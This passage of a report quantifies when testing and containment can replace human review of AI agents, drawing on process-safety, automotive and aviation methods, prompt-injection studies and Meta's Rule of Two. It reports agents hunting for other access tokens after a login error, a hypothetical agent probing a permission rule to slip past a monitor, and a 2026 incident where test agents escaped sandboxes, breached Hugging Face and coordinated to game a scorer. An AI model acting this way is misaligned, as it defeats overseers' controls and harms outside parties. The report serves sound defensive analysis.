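An engineer who approves an agent's actions meets some of these conditions. The agent waits for an answer, so time pressure comes only from the length of the queue. Live monitoring meets them less easily, because an agent can delete a database in seconds. The rule on novel faults is a problem for both approval and monitoring, because agents devise their own steps and may do harm in ways that no instruction sheet describes. A PFD of 0.1 is therefore closer to the best case for human review than to a reasonable default.

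Adding a second reviewer may help very little. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* has analysts ask why a checker would notice an error that the first person did not. If the first person tells the checker which valve to look at, analysts give the check no credit for catching a wrong choice of valve. Similarly, two engineers who read the same summary by the agent may both miss an error in it. Bridges and colleagues would in any case count the two engineers only once if they belonged to the same work group.

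### The carmakers' exchange table

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, has the closest thing to an official exchange table. It grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest. A fifth label, QM, means ordinary quality management is enough. Designers choose the level for each hazard based on how severe it is, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how well people could control it.

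If a hazard occurs only when two independent parts both fail, designers can split the hazard's safety level between the parts. Azevedo, Parker and colleagues, in *Assisted Assignment of Automotive Safety Requirements*, describe the rule as addition. QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, and the two parts' numbers must add up to at least the hazard's number.

| Original requirement | Permitted splits |
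|---|---|
| D | B + B, C + A, or D + QM |
| C | B + A, or C + QM |
| B | A + A, or B + QM |
| A | A + QM |

Splitting can save money. Azevedo and colleagues assign illustrative costs of 10 to level A, 20 to B, 40 to C and 50 to D, because anecdotal evidence suggests that the biggest cost increase is between B and C. At those costs, two level B parts total 40, compared with 50 for one level D part.

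A part may also contribute to other hazards that limit the trade. If it alone can cause a second hazard rated B, its own rating can never fall below B, whatever its partner's rating. Similarly, an engineer's approval and a sandbox might both help prevent deletions, while the approval is the only protection against a misleading email to customers. Improving the sandbox would justify less human review of deletions but not of emails.

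Every split requires the parts to be independent. Sari and Reuss (2019), in *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems*, explain that if the parts are not sufficiently independent, each inherits the original level. A D requirement then becomes D + D, so splitting it gains nothing. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* accordingly puts its rules for splitting and for analysing dependent failures in the same part of the standard.

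Azevedo and colleagues explain that the levels express how strict the requirements are, because methods for estimating how often software will fail are immature. Adding levels would be a probability calculation only if they were measured failure rates. For example, if each level stood for another factor of ten, B + B = D would mean that two parts which each fail once in 100 times fail together once in 10,000. Hardware often fails because it wears out, and engineers can count the failures of thousands of identical parts. A software fault is there from the start and has its effect whenever the right conditions arise. A level B component has been through a certain amount of analysis and testing, but its failure rate may be unknown.

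For agents, this makes the table useful for its rules but not for its numbers. A company can use it to justify splitting a strict requirement between two unlike safeguards, such as a monitor and a permission check in ordinary software, but not to work out how many test scenarios are worth one approval step.

### When one cause defeats two safeguards

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause defeats two or more safeguards together. Bridges and colleagues describe companies that take a protective system with two sensors, two valves and one controller, and analyse it as two separate systems, each with one sensor and one valve. Multiplying the two PFDs gives a very small number. But both halves need the same controller, and if it fails once in 200 demands, the whole system fails at least that often.

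The beta-factor model is a simple way to correct the product. Beta (β) is the share of each safeguard's failures that come from a cause which also defeats the other. If two safeguards each fail with probability q, then

probability that both fail ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term is the shared cause, and the second is the chance that both fail separately.

| Each safeguard fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, β = 1% | Both fail, β = 10% |
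|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 93 | 1 in 55 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 925 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 91,075 | 1 in 9,920 |

The better the safeguards, the more the shared cause matters. With a β of 10%, two weak safeguards fail together about twice as often as the simple product implies, and two excellent ones about 100 times as often. In the last column, making both safeguards ten times more reliable cuts the risk by a factor of only about 11 to 17, compared with 100 if they failed independently.

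If the monitor and the engineer both rely on the operations agent's description of what it is about to do, a misleading description could fool them both. If this causes a fifth of each one's misses, they fail together 2.6% of the time instead of 1%, and the company should expect to lose its database about once in 380 years instead of once in 1,000. The company could lower β by having the monitor read the actual command instead of the description. To estimate β, it would have to insert known harmful actions and count how many get past both.

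Bridges and colleagues are stricter. They say that LOPA does not apply at all if the layers are not independent, and that the analyst should instead use a method that traces how failures combine, such as a fault tree.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the Boeing 737 MAX, one fault both created a hazard and made it harder for people to respond. The aircraft's new engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could bring the nose down by moving the stabiliser, a surface on the tail. MCAS acted when either of two sensors reported that the wings were at too steep an angle to the oncoming air, so a single faulty sensor could set it off.

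In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing had assessed this danger. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unintended movement, counter it using the normal controls, without exceptional skill, act immediately to relieve the force on the control column, and follow a memorised procedure if necessary. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and Boeing used them for all its models. Boeing therefore rated unintended activation in normal flight as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating determined how strict the design requirements were, so Boeing was in effect using the expected pilot response in place of stricter design.

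Boeing did test the response. In a simulator, it moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, and pilots felt the column grow heavier and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop. But it did not simulate the faulty sensor, so the pilots did not face the other warnings that a false reading would set off. The control column would also have shaken to warn of a stall, and alerts would have shown that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

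In October 2018, a Lion Air crew faced the full set of warnings. According to the NTSB, they countered the first nose-down movement, then repeatedly used the switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor, and finished the flight by trimming the aircraft by hand. On the aircraft's next flight, on 29 October, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement until the last few, which they did not fully correct, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew appear to have used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the column. Flight data suggest the switches were no longer in the cutout position about 32 seconds before impact. MCAS then acted again, and all 157 people on board died.

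The pilots responded differently on each of the three flights, and none of their responses matched Boeing's assumptions, even on the flight that landed safely. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots. It stressed that it was not analysing the actions of the pilots in the two accidents, which was a matter for the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators.

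In LOPA's terms, the faulty sensor was the initiating event and also weakened the human layer meant to deal with it. In the typical values that Frederickson reproduces, a trained person who is not under stress has a PFD of 0.01, and a person under stress has one between 0.5 and 1. Boeing's assessment used categories rather than these figures, but an analyst who used the first value where the second applied would underestimate the risk by a factor of 50 to 100.

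The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure when they assume a pilot will respond correctly. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for checking such assumptions. In 2002, 16 years before the first crash, a joint study by the FAA and industry had found the existing methods unsatisfactory.

The company with the operations agent could easily repeat the simulator's omission. Suppose a network fault feeds the agent false readings, so it proposes to shut down healthy servers. The same fault would set off dozens of other alarms, and the engineer would have to judge the agent's request while dealing with them. To measure the engineer's miss rate during such a fault, the company would need to run a trial in which the engineer reviews harmful requests while other alarms are sounding.

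## Working out what a clean test record proves

A company with a new agent lacks the operating records that the reactor team had, so it has to estimate the failure rate p from tests, and the agent may pass every one. Passing them all rules out high values of p, though it doesn't show that p is zero. A short calculation gives the upper limit on p.

### The bound from zero failures

Suppose an agent fails on a fraction ε of runs, and the runs are independent. The probability that one run is clean, meaning that no failure occurs, is 1 − ε. The probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − ε)ⁿ. If that probability is small enough, a tester who sees n clean runs can reject ε as too high. The cut-off, δ, is the chance the tester accepts of clearing an agent that really does fail that often. Testers often choose 5%, which corresponds to 95% confidence. Requiring (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ and taking logarithms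 gives

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) uses this formula to calculate how many clean runs an agent should complete before it acts unattended.

| Failure rate to exclude | Clean runs needed (95% confidence) | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 30 |
| 5% | 59 | 60 |
| 2% | 149 | 150 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 600 |

The last column uses the approximation n ≈ 3/ε, which holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small ε, the logarithm of 1 − ε is about −ε. Equivalently, n clean runs exclude failure rates above about 3/n. The approximation is less accurate for short tests. After ten clean runs it gives 30%, while the exact figure is 25.9%.

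An agent that fails on 25.9% of runs would still complete ten in a row 5% of the time, so ten clean runs cannot rule out such an agent. The chance that the eleventh run fails is a different figure, which depends on what the tester believed beforehand. Taneja and Weber calculate that it is 1 in 12, or 8.3%, if every failure rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely. It would be lower if similar agents had usually proved reliable.

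The company with the operations agent requires 200 test scenarios. If each one tests a single consequential action, passing all 200 excludes failure rates above 1.5%, more than seven times the 0.2% assumed for this agent. Passing the 80 scenarios the team had finished by launch would exclude only rates above 3.7%. Excluding rates above 0.2% takes 1,497 clean runs.

A test that allows one failure can still exclude a failure rate of 5%, but it needs 93 runs instead of 59. Before testing starts, the team has to choose how many runs to do and how many failures to accept, because a team that keeps testing until the result looks good will clear bad agents more than 5% of the time. If the developers fix the fault behind a failure, the count starts again because they have a new version.

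### Showing that the failure rate has fallen

A company that wants to reduce oversight usually relies on an improvement in the agent. In the first example of the operations agent, cutting p from 0.2% to 0.1% made up for removing all review. Running the 200 scenarios can hardly distinguish these two rates, because an agent with p = 0.2% would pass all of them 67% of the time, and one with p = 0.1% would do so 82% of the time.

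*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that comparing the failure rates of two versions takes far more tests than setting an upper limit on the rate of one. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% or more takes 299 clean runs. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,679 tests of each version, and even then the tester has a one in five chance of missing it. By the same calculation, detecting a fall from 0.2% to 0.1% takes about 18,500 tests of each version.

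The company could skip the comparison and show that the new version's failure rate is below 0.1%, which takes 2,995 clean runs. That test is hard to pass. An agent that fails on exactly 0.1% of actions has a 5% chance of passing, and an agent would need a failure rate of about 0.007% to have an 80% chance.

### From one action to a period of use

A low failure rate per action can still produce many failures. In Taneja and Weber's example, an agent that fails on 0.5% of its actions takes 1,000 actions unattended. It will fail five times on average and has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once. The operations agent proposes 10,000 actions a month, so even after 598 clean runs, it could still make about 50 harmful proposals a month.

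It is safer to start from the number of failures the company can accept. To show that N actions will produce no more than F failures on average, the company needs about 3N/F clean runs. For an agent that takes 10,000 actions a month, a limit of 20 harmful proposals a month requires 1,500 clean runs, and a limit of one requires 30,000. The number of runs needed soon becomes impractical for very low failure rates.

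Some kinds of harm require an agent to complete several steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests that start an agent at each stage of a dangerous task and check whether it can complete that stage. In one example, the task has four stages and the agent fails ten times out of ten at each. The tester wants 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. The test record supports that claim for at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

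An agent's progress can accumulate across attempts. When each stage of a task is unlikely to succeed, doubling the number of attempts roughly doubles the chance of completing the task if the agent starts over each time, but multiplies it by about 16 if the agent keeps its progress. Testers therefore need to know what an agent retains between sessions, such as notes, files or passwords.

### Correlated tests

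The formula counts independent runs, but test writers often produce many scenarios from a few templates. An agent that handles one version of a scenario will probably handle the others, so each extra version adds less evidence. Kaur applies a standard correction:

effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of runs in each group of similar tests. The correlation ρ is 0 if results within a group are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With 25 runs per template and a ρ of 0.1, 600 clean runs are equivalent to about 176 independent ones, so they rule out failure rates above roughly 1.7% instead of 0.5%. Kaur treats using the corrected number in the clean-run formula as an approximation and recommends modeling the correlation statistically where it matters.

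However many times a tester repeats a task, it provides no more evidence than 1/ρ independent runs, where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) notes this limit for repeated judgements by language models. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured correlations between 0.30 and 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools. At a ρ of 0.5, 20 tasks provide at most as much evidence as 40 independent runs, however often each task is repeated. The measured correlations are for right and wrong answers, and those for harmful actions could differ.

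For a fixed number of runs, testing more tasks is better than repeating each task more often. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each. Some repetition is still useful, because an agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) found that about 54% of the variation in a coding agent's scores came from rerunning the same setup.

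Anthropic recorded no successes in 720 prompt-injection attempts. If all the attempts were independent, this would rule out success rates above 0.4% for that set of attacks. But testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, so the results may be correlated. If the ten repeats of each scenario always came out the same way, there were in effect 72 trials, and the limit is 4.1%. The right limit is somewhere between the two.

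Developers' reports often make this hard to judge. According to *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), one Anthropic result counts tasks, each attempted up to 30 times, while a Google report on Gemini counts a challenge as solved if at least one of 5 to 30 attempts succeeds. Neither figure is a count of independent trials. If a supplier reports "0%" without saying how many trials it ran or how it rounded, a buyer cannot use the formula.

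### Several kinds of task

If the company spreads 600 clean runs evenly over the operations agent's four kinds of task, it can rule out an average failure rate above 0.5% for that mix. Only 150 of those runs are deletions, so for deletions alone it can rule out only rates above 2%. If engineers later use the agent mostly for deletions, the company should rely on the 2% figure.

Testing many kinds of task separately also makes it more likely that an agent will pass at least one test by luck. Suppose a company tests 100 kinds at 95% confidence, and the agent's true failure rate is just above the limit on all of them. Taneja and Weber calculate that the agent would still pass on about five kinds, with a 99.4% chance of passing on at least one. The company can guard against this by dividing the 5% chance of a false pass among the 100 kinds. To rule out a 5% failure rate, it would then need 149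 clean runs for each kind instead of 59.

### Changes after testing

A clean test record is evidence about the version of the agent that was tested, and small changes to the agent can matter. Wiedmann and colleagues varied five parts of a coding agent's setup over more than 18,000 runs on four scientific tasks. The information they gave the agent affected its scores more than the size of the model or the time allowed. Editing an agent's instructions may therefore call for new tests as much as replacing its model does. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adds outside tools, communication protocols and reusable skills to the list of parts whose changes may call for retesting.

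The deployer may not know that anything has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. None published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it was serving was the one in its safety documents. Five documented a way to request a fixed version of a model. The deployer should use this option if it can, although the provider could still change the filters, hidden instructions or routing around the model.

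*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared tests of ChatGPT-5 from August and October 2025, both run under the same model name and through the same developer interface. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour reversed between the two tests. The August results came from an earlier benchmark study, so a difference in method could explain some of the change, but results for an older model, ChatGPT-4o, stayed about the same.

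*RADE* (2026) recommends running a fixed set of requests and a fresh set after every update, and measuring how often the system's choice to answer, refuse, escalate or act differs from before. Some choices will differ even without an update. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found disagreement rates of 2.8% and 7.0% between runs of the same model version, according to the summary in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). A company should therefore run the old version twice to learn how much difference is normal.

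This check can reveal a problem, but it takes many cases to show that old evidence still applies to a new version. If none of 200 choices change, the company can rule out a change in more than 1.5% of cases. A change in fewer cases could still push the failure rate above the 0.2% limit.

### The gap between what is tested and what runs

An organisation may also approve an agent's instructions by reading them. Taneja and Weber tested how well this predicts what the agent does. They studied skills, which are folders of instructions for a particular task. An agent using the model Claude Sonnet 5 followed the documentation of 39 skills in a sandbox and ran 144 commands.

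| Executed command | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Appeared word for word in the documentation | 2 | 1.4% |
| Differed, but had a type of consequence found in the documented code | 92 | 63.9% |
| Had a type of consequence absent from the documented code | 50 | 34.7% |

In one case, the documentation gave a single command to download and run an installer. When that didn't work, the agent downloaded the file separately and read it. A list of approved commands copied from the documentation would have blocked nearly everything the agent did.

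The 34.7% is less alarming than it sounds, because all 50 commands were in the general category of shell commands and none was in a more severe category than the documented ones. A reviewer who read the documentation for this sample would have failed to predict many of the commands but would not have missed a more dangerous type. The 50 commands came from 14 of the 39 skills, and the sample covered only the small minority of skills whose documented code had a more specific type of consequence.

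A test that runs the agent can still miss dangerous actions if the test environment is unrealistic. Taneja and Weber also chose skills whose documentation included an action that their system never allows unattended, such as running code straight from the internet. The agent attempted such an action with 4 of 54 skills in an early test, and with 23 of 53 in a later test where permitted commands actually ran. A pilot suggested that the early count was lower because commands did not run, so the agent used up its four turns checking its tools and never reached the installation. They also changed how they selected the skills, which may account for some of the difference.

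A test run may also be clean only because a time limit stopped the agent before it could do any harm. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites cybersecurity tests in which agents kept improving as testers let them process more tokens, up to 50 million.

More runs cannot fix an unrepresentative test. Suppose the operations agent mistakes any database with "test" in its name for a disposable copy. If none of the scenarios includes such a name, the agent could pass a million runs and still fail on its first day of deployment. Kaur points out more generally that a clean test on one set of inputs places no limit on failures in another, unless the tester has reason to think the two are alike. Clean runs collected while people approve each action have a related weakness, because the reviewers may have stopped the failures.

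### What adversarial testing adds

Adversarial testers keep changing an attack until it works, so they can find in a day a fault that ordinary tests would almost never trigger. A failure they can reproduce proves that the agent can fail that way, and developers can then try to fix the cause.

The share of attacks that succeed measures how often an agent fails when people are trying to break it, which is different from its failure rate in ordinary use. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (2026), by researchers at the security company Gray Swan AI, Meta and other organisations, reports on a competition in which 464 people made 272,000 prompt-injection attempts. Of those attempts, 8,648 succeeded, and the success rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across 13 models.

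To estimate how often attacks will succeed in use, a company also needs to know how often its agent encounters them. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the operations agent's actions involves a document with hidden instructions, and 2% of these attacks work. At 10,000 actions a month, the company should expect about one successful attack every five months. If an attacker then sends the agent 1,000 such documents in a month, the company should expect 20 successful attacks that month, although the success rate per attack is still 2%.

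The rate also depends on how testers count. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition in which about 3% of 1.8 million attempts succeeded. On a selected set of attacks, a single try produced 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours, and ten tries produced nearly all of them for most models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that comparing two success rates is meaningful only if they measure comparable things. Differences in the attackers' goals, the number of tries or the standard for success can make one system look safer than another when it isn't.

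An attack campaign that finds nothing can be strong evidence that an agent is safe, depending on how well the campaign separates safe agents from unsafe ones. Kaur gives the example of a campaign that would break 90% of unsafe agents and 10% of safe ones. A safe agent is nine times as likely as an unsafe one to survive it. If the campaign would instead break 85% of safe agents, a safe agent is only 1.5 times as likely to survive. Testers can estimate how often a campaign would break unsafe agents by attacking a model they know has the fault they are looking for. They should count the whole campaign as one trial, because each attempt builds on the last.

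### How well tests predict behaviour in use

OpenAI has checked some of its forecasts against what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, measured how often it misbehaved, and compared this with the model's behaviour in real use.

When the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5, their method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. OpenAI's existing tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, were right 54% of the time, little better than chance.

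The method's estimates of the rate itself were rougher, generally within a factor of two to five. The worst estimate for GPT-5.4 was of how often the model would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Overall, the method was no more accurate than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real one, and estimate that with a perfect match the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

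Agents are harder to forecast because their tools depend on files and services that keep changing. Williams and colleagues gave a simulator access to the original records, code and read-only services for a coding agent. After that, another model could no longer tell simulated sessions from real ones. This shows that the simulation was realistic, but not that it can accurately forecast failures after release.

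Public agent benchmarks have a mixed record of predicting even ordinary task success. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui et al., 2026) discusses a competition in which teams saw their scores on public tasks before organisers ran hidden ones. For planning, the public and hidden rankings correlated at 0.69 across 20 teams, but hidden scores averaged 11.3 points lower. For execution, the correlation was −0.13 across 13 teams, too few to show much either way.

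*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that testing agents on a subset of a benchmark's tasks preserved their rankings better than their scores. Such a subset may help a company choose between agents, but a company trading oversight against testing needs to know an agent's failure rate, which a ranking doesn't provide.

Even OpenAI's forecasts for chat were often wrong by more than a factor of two. A company that predicts from tests alone that p will halve should therefore keep its reviewers until it has measured the failure rate in use.

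## Limiting what the agent can damage

A company that doesn't yet know how often its agent will fail can still limit the damage from each failure. In the residual-risk equation, these limits lower k, the share of missed harmful actions that do damage. Parts of k are easier to measure than p, because engineers can have a script attempt a forbidden action and see whether the limits stop it, without waiting for the agent to try it.

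### How containment lowers k

Isolated execution confines mistakes to a place where they do little harm. The operations agent can write a script and test it on a copy of a server, where a wrong command damages only the copy. But its job is to change live servers, so the company needs other limits for when the agent runs the script on them.

Network restrictions let the agent connect only to approved addresses. Limited credentials give the agent its own account with only the rights its tasks need, instead of using an engineer's account as Amazon's Kiro did. A limited account helps only if the agent cannot reach any others. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that met a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens.

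A spending cap limits the size of a loss. If the operations agent can rent at most $200 of extra servers a day, it can waste no more than $6,000 in a 30-day month. A cap doesn't stop small losses, but if the company counts only losses above $1,000 as damage, overspending has to go unnoticed for more than five days to count.

The company can also make actions reversible, for example by saving the old version of every settings file before the agent changes it. Similarly, with delayed commitment, the system accepts the agent's request but waits before making it final. An email might sit in the outbox for ten minutes, and deleted data might stay recoverable for 30 days. Unlike an action that needs approval, a delayed action goes ahead if nobody objects.

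### Replacing review for reversible actions

Suppose 9,000 of the operations agent's 10,000 monthly actions are reversible, and the failure rate is 0.2% for both reversible and irreversible actions. At first, engineers review every action and miss half of the harmful ones, and k is 0.2 for both kinds. The company then adds automatic backups, which lower k to 0.1 for reversible actions, and stops reviewing those actions.

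| | Harmful actions per month | m | k | Damaging failures per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, before | 18 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Reversible, after | 18 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Irreversible, before and after | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The total stays at two damaging failures a month. At a minute per action, review time falls from 167 hours to 17. The company could spend some of the saved time checking irreversible actions more carefully.

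The value of k depends on people as well as backups, because someone has to notice the mistake while the company can still undo it. If staff notice 95% of mistakes in time and 95% of restorations work, the company reverses about 90%, and k is about 0.1. If staff notice only 60% in time, k is 0.43, and the reversible actions cause 7.7 damaging failures a month instead of 1.8. Stopping review could lower the share of mistakes noticed in time, because the reviewers may have been the people noticing them. The company therefore needs another way to find mistakes, such as automatic checks that each service still works after a change.

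The company should classify an action as reversible only if it can undo the consequences, which is harder than undoing the command. An engineer can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but cannot make an outsider forget the data they read in the meantime. Similarly, restoring a service doesn't undo the outage.

Anthropic uses reversibility this way in Claude Code's automatic mode. The agent can edit files inside the user's project without sending each edit to the classifier, partly because version control records every change and people can review the edits later. The default rules block actions that cause irreversible loss, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk.

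### What containment costs

Containment makes an agent less useful and takes work to maintain. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone must configure each new capability and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

Blocking legitimate actions can use up much of the time saved on review. Suppose tighter permissions block 1,000 legitimate actions a month, and engineers need five minutes to do each one by hand. That takes 83 hours, more than half of the 150 hours the company saved. Engineers will then want to loosen the permissions, and each exception may raise k. If nobody measures k again, the company may keep reviewing less because of limits that have since been loosened.

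### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives an explicit rule for when technical limits can replace human supervision. The rule deals with prompt injection, which Meta considers an unsolved weakness of all large language models. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse such attacks, Meta wants an agent to have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
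- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should not operate autonomously. It needs supervision, through human approval or another reliable form of validation.

Meta explains the rule with an email assistant. An attacker sends a message containing a hidden instruction to collect the user's private emails and forward them. The attack works only if the assistant can read the message, open the inbox and send mail. The developer can block the attack by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, keeping private data away from it, or having a person check each draft to a new recipient.

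Another of Meta's examples replaces some human review with containment. A coding agent works on a company's internal systems, and its developers want few human interruptions. They filter what the agent reads by author, so it can use and change sensitive systems without reading text from strangers. People still review content that the filter may have excluded wrongly.

The operations agent has all three properties, because it reads customers' support tickets, has access to live servers and can change them. The company could divide the work between two agents. One would read the tickets and fill in a form by choosing a server and a type of fault from fixed lists. The other would see only the form and make the change. The form must have no free-text field, since an attacker could use one to pass hidden instructions to the second agent. An attacker could still trick the first agent into choosing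 the wrong server, so the company would also have to limit what the second agent can do in response to a form.

The Rule of Two is easy to check, but it gives only a yes or no, not a measure of how much oversight a restriction can replace. An agent that can read one private document counts the same as one that can read a whole customer database. The rule also relies on supervision in the most dangerous case, when an agent has all three properties. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of dangerous commands, as in the Anthropic experiment, adding them reduces risk far less than removing one of the properties would. Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning and that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes.

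### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aircraft engineers also have to limit software they cannot fully verify, such as a flight controller that uses machine learning. ASTM F3269, a standard first published for drones in 2017, describes a method for this called run-time assurance. The complex software flies the aircraft while a much simpler monitor, which engineers can verify, checks that the aircraft stays within safe limits. If the aircraft is about to exceed those limits, the monitor switches control to a simple fallback, which might make a drone hover or land.

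The monitor has to act while the fallback can still work. Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres a second towards a boundary it must not cross, and the fallback needs 60 metres to turn it around. If the monitor takes half a second to respond, the drone covers another 10 metres in that time, so the monitor must start responding when the drone is at least 70 metres from the boundary.

With this design, engineers do not have to prove that the complex software always behaves safely. They still have to verify the monitor, the switch and the fallback, and make sure that the monitor's sensors are reliable. They also need a limit that a simple program can check, such as a minimum distance to a boundary. No simple program can check whether an email will mislead a customer.

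For the operations agent, a small program could count the working servers and refuse any shutdown that would leave fewer than eight of ten running, whatever the agent's reason for it. Refusing is usually a safe fallback, but stopping the agent halfway through moving a database could leave both copies unusable. For that task, the fallback would have to restore the original.

### A safeguard that might be perfect

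The simplicity of such a monitor can also justify a stronger claim about risk. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, analyse a system with two safety channels, either of which can prevent an accident. Channel A is complex, and its developers presume that it contains faults. Channel B is so simple, and its developers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail. They show that

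P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is not perfect)

P(system fails) and P(A fails) refer to a single demand, an occasion when the system has to prevent an accident. If B is perfect, the system cannot fail. Otherwise, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that B fails every time A does. So the system can fail only when A fails and B is imperfect.

An assessor can multiply these two probabilities even if the channels don't fail independently. B's design is either perfect or not, and that doesn't change from one demand to the next. If the assessor knows A's failure probability on a random demand, learning whether B is perfect doesn't change it. This reasoning does not apply when both channels sometimes fail. In that case, as Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues explain in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, an assessor cannot simply multiply the channels'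 failure probabilities.

The company with the operations agent wanted to limit losses of its customer database to one in 1,000 years, assuming one attempted deletion a year. Suppose its automated monitor misses 10% of attempts. The company adds a permission rule that refuses to delete any database on a protected list, and estimates a 1% chance that the rule has any flaw. The probability of losing the database on each attempt is then at most 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, which meets the target without requiring an engineer's approval.

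A permission rule known to miss 1% of attempts would justify much less, because those attempts might all be among the 10% that the monitor misses. Both safeguards would then fail on 1% of attempts, and the company could lose the database once in 100 years.

The 1% chance of a flaw means that if 100 companies each used a rule built and checked in the same way, about one of the rules would be flawed. The company with that rule might lose its database every ten years, while the others would never lose one this way. Clean runs alone cannot establish the 1% figure. The company would need a proof or an exhaustive check of the rule, along with some record of how often similar checks have missed a flaw.

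The company is unsure of both numbers, and its doubts may be connected. If its engineers have misunderstood which databases are live, both the monitor and the rule may be worse than they think. Suppose the two figures are equally likely to be 2% and 0.2% or 18% and 1.8%. The averages are still 10% and 1%, but the average of the products is 0.00164, so the company should plan for a loss about once in 610 years. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) derive bounds that need only the assessor's beliefs about each channel separately, but these bounds are more cautious.

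A further difficulty is that a capable agent might search the permission rule for weaknesses and attempt a deletion only after finding a flaw, in a form that the monitor will miss. Whether it attempts a deletion would then depend on whether the rule has a flaw, so the company could no longer multiply by the monitor's usual 10% and could rely only on the 1%. A perfect rule would still hold however long the agent searched.

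Few of an agent's safeguards are simple enough for this argument. Good candidates include a spending counter, a rule that refuses a fixed set of actions, and a recovery period that nobody can shorten. The claim that a safeguard is perfect must cover how the company has set it up as well as its code, because correct code won't protect a new database that is missing from the protected list. Language-model monitors and human reviewers don't qualify. Most sandboxes don't either, because they rely on large operating systems and supporting services in which people regularly find new flaws.

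### Containment failures during tests in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI says the agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access and got software packages through an internal service. Agents got around these limits and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production server workers, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

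METR, which evaluates AI models, and the safety organisation Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes exchanged messages on an improvised board, and 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. The separate sandboxes therefore did not provide 1,200 independent barriers. The investigation did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so the explanation of why they failed comes from OpenAI.

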